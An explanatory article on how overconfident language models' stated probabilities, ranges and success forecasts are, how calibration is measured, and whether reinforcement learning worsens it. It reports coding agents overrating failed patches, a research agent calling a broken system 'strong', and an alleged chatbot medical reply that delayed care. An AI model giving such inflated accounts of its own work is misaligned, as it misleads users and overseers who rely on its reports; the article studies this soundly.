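# Overconfidence in language models' numerical outputs and whether reinforcement learning reduces it

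## What does it mean for a model's number to be overconfident?

Large language models, which power AI coding agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give numerical estimates, such as a 90% chance that an answer is right, a range for next year's sales, or a count of the steps left in a task. Such a number is overconfident when it implies more certainty or progress than the results support. Researchers check for overconfidence by comparing many of a model's numbers with the actual outcomes. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and the choice of reward can change how trustworthy the numbers are.

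*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants an AI agent to fix an error in a login service. She asks for the chance of success before work starts, and the model estimates 72%. Partway through, another agent running on the same model inspects the work and estimates 78%. A reviewing agent then reads the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimates 92%. An agent instructed to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. The paper notes that if such estimates were reliable, a team could accept high-scoring patches automatically and send only the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Under that rule, this patch would have been accepted without human review.

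### Four kinds of number

The engineer's 92% is a probability that a finished piece of work is correct. Models give the same kind of number when they answer factual questions. The answer is either right or wrong, and the percentage is the model's stated confidence that it is right.

Her 72% was a forecast because it came before any code existed. It concerned a series of file edits, commands and tests that the agent had yet to carry out. Forecasts of outside events, such as an election or a price, have the same form, but their outcomes don't depend on the quality of the model's own work.

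A model can also express confidence by giving a range around its estimate. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) set the confidence level themselves and asked the model for a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with that level of certainty. In one of their examples, the true value is three, the recommended number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine, so a range of 3 to 6 contains it but a range of 1 to 2 does not.

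Some numbers are not probabilities but still affect what a partner does. In the word game Codenames, as described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), one player gives a one-word clue and a number, and a teammate who cannot see which words are the targets may then guess up to that number plus one. A player who gives the clue "metal" and the number 3 is promising that "metal" will lead the teammate to three words. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a simplified version in which the partner may guess at most as many words as the model selected for its clue. If the number is too high, the partner uses guesses on words that the clue does not point to.

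A person can also be in the partner's position. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in a California court, alleges that ChatGPT-4o told a Florida pastor that his dizzy spells would count as serious only after at least 8 to 10 more "episodes". According to the complaint, he stayed in his recliner and a couple of weeks later had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which his doctors attributed to lack of movement. OpenAI's position, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), is that the chatbot is not a replacement for medical professionals. The alleged number served as a safety margin, but it came without a percentage to show how doubtful it was.

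### A wrong number and an overconfident one

One failed patch does not show that 92% was too high. If a model gives a hundred patches a 92% chance of working and those estimates are accurate, about eight patches will still fail. Four optimistic estimates are also not four times as much evidence of overconfidence, since they all came from one model on one task.

Evidence of overconfidence comes from comparing many estimates with their outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues ran the same kind of review on 100 programming tasks, where agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success. If that average had been accurate, about 27 patches would have failed, give or take four or five by chance, but 65 did.

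A model that guesses blindly between two options and states 99% confidence is overconfident even when it guesses correctly.

When a model gives a number to direct a partner, a shortfall may be the partner's fault. In a game log printed in *MINDGAMES*, a player gave the clue "metal" with the number 3, and the teammate found "brass" and "plant" but then failed to produce a valid guess. The player may have overstated the number, or the clue may equally have been sound and the teammate's reply malformed. Telling which is the case requires many games, preferably with more than one partner.

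### Overestimation and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence" in psychology: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A student who believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, when she got three, overestimates her performance. A student who thinks her score is the best in the class, when half the class did better, shows overplacement. This matters less here because few of the numbers at issue compare a model with its peers. Overprecision is excessive certainty about a belief. Researchers usually test for it by asking people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and requesting a range they are 90% certain contains the answer. People's ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

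Overprecision can occur without overestimation. In an example from the same paper, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, but 20 of them scored above 5. The students were too sure that they had done badly.

Confidence in a single answer cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Suppose a person is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and answers "liqueur" with 95% certainty when 70% would be fair. That person overrates both the answer and the precision of the knowledge behind it. Moore and Healy consider this ambiguity a flaw in most of the research on overestimation, about 74% of which relied on confidence in single items. Much of the work on language models has the same design. Asking for ranges tests overprecision directly, and asking for a guess at the total score on a set of questions tests overestimation.

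Overconfidence also depends on the difficulty of the test. People who have only a vague sense of how they did on a quiz tend to guess a score between the one they expected beforehand and the one they got. That guess is too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. Moore and Healy use this to explain why the same people can look overconfident in one study and underconfident in the next. A figure for a model's overestimation also needs to be reported with the test's difficulty, since a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

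### Measuring the gap

Take ten answers, each given with a stated confidence of 90%, of which six are right.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Here only 60% were, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Real models give a mixture of percentages, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compute it by sorting the answers into ten groups of similar confidence. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all the answers:

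ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

All ten answers in the example fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.30. Because the formula drops the sign, a very underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as the average estimate minus the true success rate. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the chance that coding attempts would succeed when they were three-quarters done. Its estimates averaged 17%, but 27% of the attempts succeeded, so it was underconfident on average, with an ECE of 0.21.

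The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome, averaged over all the answers. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Each of the six right answers contributes (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33.

If the same model states 60% on all ten answers, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score falls to 0.24. But the change doesn't help a person choose which answers to check, because every answer has the same confidence. The confidences lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5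 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

The table adds two more ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

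The estimates in the last row rank the answers perfectly but have the worst Brier score of the four. Someone who knew the pattern could accept the answers rated 99% and reject those rated 95%, but anyone who took the numbers literally would accept everything. The opposite combination, good calibration with poor ranking, also occurs in practice. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers' estimates after the fact to fit the observed success rate, the ECE fell to 0.01. This kind of rescaling does not change the order of the estimates, and their AUROC had been only 0.58, so the corrected estimates matched the success rate on average but were still of little help in picking out the bad patches.

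Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, is the counterpart of calibration for ranges. About nine out of ten 90% ranges should contain the true value, and if only six do, coverage is 60%. A model can get high coverage by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a trillion, so width matters too. Bahaj and colleagues asked for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95% and checked whether the ranges widened as the level rose, as they should.

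### Stated confidence and next-word probability

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Those probabilities are another measure of how sure the model is, and they may not match the percentage it writes.

A token probability depends on how an answer is worded as well as what it means. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so a low probability for any one wording is little evidence of whether it favours Paris over Rome. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample many answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This is a third measure, separate from the written percentage and the probability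 of a single wording.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because the stated confidences were fixed. Token probability was therefore the worse measure after the bare question and the better one after the original prompt. These results suggest that a claim that one measure beats the other means little without the exact prompt.

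The percentage a model writes appears to reflect more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found information about confidence inside Google's Gemma 3 27B at the position just after the answer, before the model writes its rating. When they replaced the internal activity at that position in a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, though the question and answer were unchanged. This internal signal explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

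Training can therefore move the two measures differently. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) documents that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's next-token probabilities on fewer options, which makes the model surer in that sense, whatever percentage it would write. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multi-step factual questions with a reward for correct answers only, and asked it for a percentage only at test time. Its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same answers. The token probabilities thus held some information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the percentages lacked. Neither measure was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37 for the percentages and 0.36 for the token probabilities. Damani and colleagues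 attribute the token probabilities' poor calibration to the model's habit of settling on an answer while it reasons, which makes the answer tokens nearly certain by the time it writes them.

### Scoring rules and reinforcement learning

To train a model to give honest percentages, developers need a scoring method that does not reward exaggeration. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, as are the logarithmic and spherical scores that Damani and colleagues also list. Under such a rule, no single percentage applied to all ten answers in the ten-answer example scores better than 60%.

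The distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, is not a proper scoring rule. If six of ten answers are correct, stating 60% on all ten gives an average distance of 0.48, stating 90% gives 0.42, and stating 100% gives 0.40. A model trained to reduce that distance would learn to express certainty.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a program or another model gives each response a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt. Deshpande and colleagues, who use a variant of GRPO, sample 32 responses per prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a right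 answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 8 of the 32 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on how far one step can go. Deshpande and colleagues discard groups in which all 32 responses earn the same reward, because there is nothing to compare.

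The procedure is the same wherever the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it comes from a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer, so the method needs human judgements. Reasoning models are usually trained on correctness alone. A program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and a right answer gets the same 1 whether it is presented as certain or as a guess. A confidence reward adds a term, such as the Brier score, for how well the stated percentage matched the outcome. For the Codenames clues, Deshpande and colleagues used a second language model, which they did not train, as the guesser and based the reward on which words it picked.

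## How overconfident are the numbers that models give?

In a July 2026 test on multiple-choice questions, the best models' stated confidence was close to their actual accuracy. The same models were much too confident when researchers asked them for ranges, and models asked to predict their own success at coding mostly overestimated it. These studies appeared between April 2025 and August 2026, so they don't cover models released later.

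### Confidence in a single answer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. Every question had four options, and the model had to give an answer and a whole-number probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions were physical puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. The others asked for multi-step arithmetic, for single words from well-known books, and for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

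The last column of the table gives the Brier score that each would have earned by stating its own overall accuracy on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
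| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.17 | 0.251 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the constant-confidence score by a wide margin, so their percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the physical puzzles and the book questions.

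ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. That comparison is harsher than it looks, since even perfect calibration at a constant 60% scores 0.24. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five with a score of 0.191, although constant confidence at its accuracy of 67% would have earned it 0.22. Of the five, only Flash-Lite did much worse than constant confidence would have done.

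The underconfidence was clearest on the unknowable questions. The stronger models stated 25% confidence on these, as the prompt told them to when guessing, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Some options were evidently easier to rule out than the question-writer intended. This underconfidence is a mild fault, and because it depends on how the test was built, it is weak evidence that such models would be underconfident elsewhere.

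Larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. With more reasoning, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but it was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models did not always score better, since Flash-Lite was among the newest in the test.

Models gave much higher percentages when answering questions about data tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), the average stated confidence was 88.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 95% and 99% for the four other models. These averages show overconfidence only if accuracy is lower, but percentages in such a narrow range leave little room to mark doubtful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model whose stated confidence separated right from wrong answers substantially better than chance (AUROC 0.81).

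### Ranges that ignore the requested level

A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that few people would know, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The accepted answer is about 10¹³. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The paper uses 500 questions for testing and another 500 for fitting corrections. The model had to give a range between two powers of ten that would contain the answer with a stated confidence, from 90% to 99.8%.

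The main tests covered small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, their 99% confidence intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time, and asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. Three open models showed the same overconfidence.

Bahaj and colleagues had found a similar pattern some months earlier with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They took numerical questions from three sources: company financial reports (3,262 questions), medical exams (2,058) and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (1,606). Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, so its results can be compared. Each row shows how often its ranges contained the true value at each requested confidence level.

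| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% | |
| Medical exams | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% | |
| MMLU | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% | |
| Fermi questions | | | | 63% | 59% | 64% |

Coverage depends heavily on the subject and hardly at all on the confidence level requested in the prompt. Ranges requested at 95% were far too narrow for financial reports, while ranges requested at 60% were slightly too wide for MMLU. Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the requested level and the width of the range. This is weaker evidence than the nearly constant coverage across levels, because the true values run into the trillions and a few enormous ranges can dominate the correlation.

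Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call a perception tunnel. In their account, the information in a model supports a whole distribution of possible answers, but each reply draws on only one randomly positioned slice of it. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a request for a 99% range produces the middle 99% of the slice, which covers 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the full distribution. A 90% range covers 0.90 × 0.65, or 59%. Coverage therefore levels off near the slice's share of the probability, however high the requested confidence.

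The theory also suggests that, because the slice moves from one reply to the next, a user could correct the overconfidence by asking the same question many times, then taking a very low percentile of the lower bounds and a very high percentile of the upper ones. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if their assumption holds, this recovers the correct range for the full distribution even when the size of the slice is unknown. They don't test the method experimentally.

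Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges for each medical question, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, and coverage rose from 60% to about 71%. That fits the theory, although any set of differing ranges will cover more when combined. The model's results on MMLU fit less well. Its 60% ranges contained the answer 69% of the time, and 81% when it was prompted to reason step by step. Under the theory, a 60% range can cover at most 60% of the model's full distribution, so coverage above 60% would mean that the distribution itself was too wide. A simpler explanation for the results of both studies is that these models write much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt specifies.

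GPT-4o-mini did worse when it was shown three of its own earlier ranges for a medical question and asked to propose a better one. The new ranges contained the answer only 51% of the time.

### Scoring a range and widening it

The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines width and misses in a single number:

score = (upper bound − lower bound) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the range to the true value)

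Here α is the share of misses the stated level allows, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. The distance is zero when the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better.

In the pennies example, the answer is 10¹³, and widths and misses are measured in powers of ten. If a model gives a 90% range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², the range has a width of 2 and misses the answer by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1, or 22. A range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ has a width of 5 and contains the answer, so it scores 5. If the narrow range had been labeled 99%, the same miss would have added 200 points instead of 20.

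The score is a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper bound of a 90% range by a small amount increases the penalty for width by that amount, but reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times as much whenever the truth lies above the range. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher value exceeds 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

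Epstein and colleagues then corrected the ranges without changing the model, using a method called conformal prediction, which needs a set of questions with known answers. For each question, they measured how far the true value fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the value fell inside. They sorted these distances and picked one near the top of the list, at a position set by the desired coverage. They then widened every new range by that amount at both ends.

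With 19 known questions and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, so we take the 18th smallest distance. If that distance is 2, the pennies range widens from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² to become 10⁸ to 10¹⁴. The wider range contains the answer, and its score falls from 22 to 6.

The method guarantees at least the target coverage on average, however poor the original ranges were, but only if the new questions come from the same pool as the known ones. In the FermiEval tests, it brought all the commercial models close to their stated levels and cut the average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59% for 99% ranges. The correction adds the same width to every range, so it does not show which estimates are less reliable.

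GPT-4o-mini's next-token probabilities gave better coverage than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues took the probability that the model assigned to each possible power of ten and kept adding the most likely values until their total probability passed the target. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. At the 90% level, however, the extra width outweighed the better coverage, and the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3.

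### Ranges for future quantities

Stronger models do better, but none of those tested has reached its stated confidence level. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) collected 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. They asked 11 models for 90% ranges and, in the main test, let each model search about 320,000 news articles first. Every model's training data ended before September 2025, so none could have memorised the answers.

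Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, GPT-5.4 at 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.6%. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, came last with 62.7% and 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can move each figure by a point or so either way, so the order of models with close scores means little. But the 11-point gap between the best model's coverage and the intended 90% is far too large to be due to chance. Still, 79% is respectable by human standards. In the research that Moore and Healy describe, people's 90% ranges contain the answer less than half the time, though on different questions.

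Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also have the two best Brier scores on the multiple-choice test, so good calibration on one kind of number evidently does not ensure good calibration on another.

Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on the logarithms of the values so that questions about billions would not outweigh questions about percentages. GPT-5.1's ranges covered 74.6% of the true values, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4's, but scored clearly better because they were tighter around the likely outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still covered only 68%.

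In a separate test that supplied background text instead of a search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 73%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 63% to 65%. GPT-5.1 did not improve, with coverage of 77% at low effort, 78% at medium and 76% at high. Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is large compared with the noise.

The models' ranges missed large values more often than small ones. When the answer lay between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models fell below 65% and several below 50%. The models gave relatively wider ranges where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough to make up for the larger errors.

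In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models gave intervals that contained the true value more often than their predecessors' did. But coverage rose by less than one point from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, so the trend does not show that each release brings a real improvement.

Coverage also fell as the models searched more, from about 86% on questions where they searched once to 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty, since models search more when an answer is hard to find. A user could trust a range less when the model searched many times before giving it.

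Unlike the small models in the earlier studies, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their ranges when the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough. Their coverage therefore fell further short of the requested level at 95% than at 80%.

### Predicting success at a task

An agent about to spend hours on a job needs to estimate how likely it is to finish. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well language models make this estimate in three experiments with coding tasks.

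The first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem before trying it, and attempted the problem separately. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". All the models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families still overestimated their success rate. Most did better than chance at telling which problems they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the other two families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before making its estimate.

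In the second experiment, the model's predictions affected its earnings. The model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore break even on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences for each model.

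By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at picking out the solvable tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even after it had failed half the time.

The models' decisions closely followed their stated percentages. For each model, a rule of accepting above a cutoff percentage and declining below it reproduced nearly all its choices, with the cutoff allowed to vary with the model's earnings so far. This suggests that the percentages are meaningful, since they predict what the model will do. The models were somewhat risk-averse but otherwise chose sensibly given their estimates. Their losses came mainly from those estimates being too high.

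The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 longer software repairs. After every command, up to a limit of 70, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the fault. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. For the Sonnet models, discrimination improved early, as confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, then fell below its starting level as confidence crept up on the tasks they would fail. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

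Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident about coding attempts that were three-quarters done, so confidence does not always drift upwards during a task. The two studies used different models and methods, and their conflicting results are a reason not to assume a general rule.

On longer jobs, models also express optimism in words. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave AI agents five machine-learning research problems from published papers, with the original solutions removed. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs. In another run, on a reinforcement learning problem, the researchers gave the agent a hint about the published solution. When returns (the score on that problem) were near zero, the agent wrote that they "should improve substantially". Later it described its system as in a "strong state" with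 an average return of about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. The agent made each forecast after changing the code or launching a job, with no test result to support it.

These remarks contain no percentages, so they can't be used to compute a calibration error, and the researchers chose them as striking examples. They do show one way an estimate of progress goes wrong. A component that was supposed to generate training data produced nothing throughout that run. In another run, when the log file stopped updating, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 attributed this to delayed writing and waited eight hours for a job that had crashed.

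### Beliefs about hidden facts

The most extreme figures come from *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), which used a form of chess where a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from the fourth turn a player may secretly transfer that status to another piece. On every turn the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. The software recorded the true location.

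Joshi looked at the captures Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made on squares that it had just said were more than 50% likely to hold the royal piece. In the first batch of games, none of 22 such captures took the royal piece. In a second batch, one of 40 did. On average, a calibrated model would have been right in more than 31 of the 62 cases.

Other models did better on smaller samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 with a higher output length limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, but eight captures are too few to show whether it was overconfident. Flash-Lite also had the worst Brier score on the multiple-choice test, so its result is a poor guide to models in general.

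Confident guesses are also hard to get right in this game. Players capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be royal. The opponent was a fixed program that moved its royal status at nearly random times, and no method that Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal records, reliably beat spreading the probability equally over all the opponent's pieces. This explains why the guesses were wrong, but a calibrated model would have given low probabilities. Flash-Lite's estimates did worse than the equal spread across all the turns on which the location was uncertain, not only at captures.

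A model could win even when these beliefs were wrong. In one game Flash-Lite put a 70% probability on the royal piece being on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be the royal one, so the model won. A developer who looked only at results would have counted the game as a success.

### How much depends on the question

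Changes in the prompt's wording can move these figures by several percentage points. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, compared with 75% when the prompt specified 90% confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67% and 74%. Without a stated level, there is no exact target to compare these results with, but someone who asks only for a likely range should expect it to miss the true value about one time in three.

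Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage from 68% to 80% on Bahaj and colleagues' MMLU questions, and from 60% to 67% on their medical questions. It barely changed GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage, so prompts need to be tested on each model.

Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident when rating an answer they had already given than when predicting their success beforehand. In their own prompts, they strongly warned the models against overconfidence, and in the contract prompt they told the model to treat past failures as a sign of it, but the models remained overconfident. They did not test prompts without the warnings, so their experiments cannot show how much the warnings helped.

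Wording can also determine which of two measures looks better calibrated. Kim and Kang, who studied token probabilities, tested 12 configurations. According to Joshi, in half of them, which measure had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) depended on which answer the researchers scored and what text came before it.

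## What makes language models overconfident?

Researchers have proposed causes of overconfidence in both stages of chatbot training, pretraining and post-training, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant, first with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually with reinforcement learning, such as RLHF.

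### Imitation of human certainty

A language model writes a percentage the same way it writes any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has therefore learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. People are a poor example to copy, since the ranges they give are usually too narrow as well.

Base models offer the closest thing to a test of this idea, because they have only learned to continue text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each in a base and a post-trained version. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it. One method was to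 ask the model for a percentage. Another was to ask whether the answer was correct and measure the probability of the token "true".

For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the probability the model assigned to "true" had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, while the percentages it wrote had an ECE of 0.52. Only a quarter of the options were right, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.25 of that 0.52, and the rest must be overconfidence. The written percentages were therefore much too high before any preference training. This fits the imitation explanation, but a base model may also be bad at answering when asked directly for a percentage.

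Overconfidence also depends on the format in which a model is asked to respond. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) measured how often a model expressed certainty when it should have been uncertain. The model did so 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a numerical score. When giving scores, it nearly always chose 5, the top of the scale. Because the rate varied so much by format, part of the problem seems to lie in how models write numbers.

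Another assumption of the imitation theory is that people favour high round numbers, such as 90% or 95%, when they write down their confidence. This assumption remains a conjecture, because none of these studies counted such numbers in training text or checked how often the claims attached to them were true. Models also don't copy people faithfully. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) notes that models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%, and reports that their confidence diverged from human behaviour.

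### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models' next-word probabilities are much better calibrated than the percentages the models write. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, citing Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), say these probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining and become less so in post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the GPT-4 report's multiple-choice charts, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

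Pretraining encourages calibration because it uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives a group of continuations a total probability of 80%, but they occur only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether the text falls in that group is −0.6 × ln 0.8 − 0.4 × ln 0.2, or 0.78. If the model lowers the total to 60%, the loss falls to 0.67. Kalai and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a model with such a mismatch could still lower its loss. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so this pressure towards calibration no longer applies.

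A model can have well-calibrated next-word probabilities and still produce overconfident text. For example, a base model with no information about a person's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by assigning equal probability to each of the 365 dates. Its output would still be one specific date, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change on their six models using the probabilities of the answer letters. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. ECE rose to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat template, the formatting that separates user text from assistant text, so most of the increase came from post-training itself. The comparison does not show which post-training step was responsible, because the post-trained models had gone through all of them.

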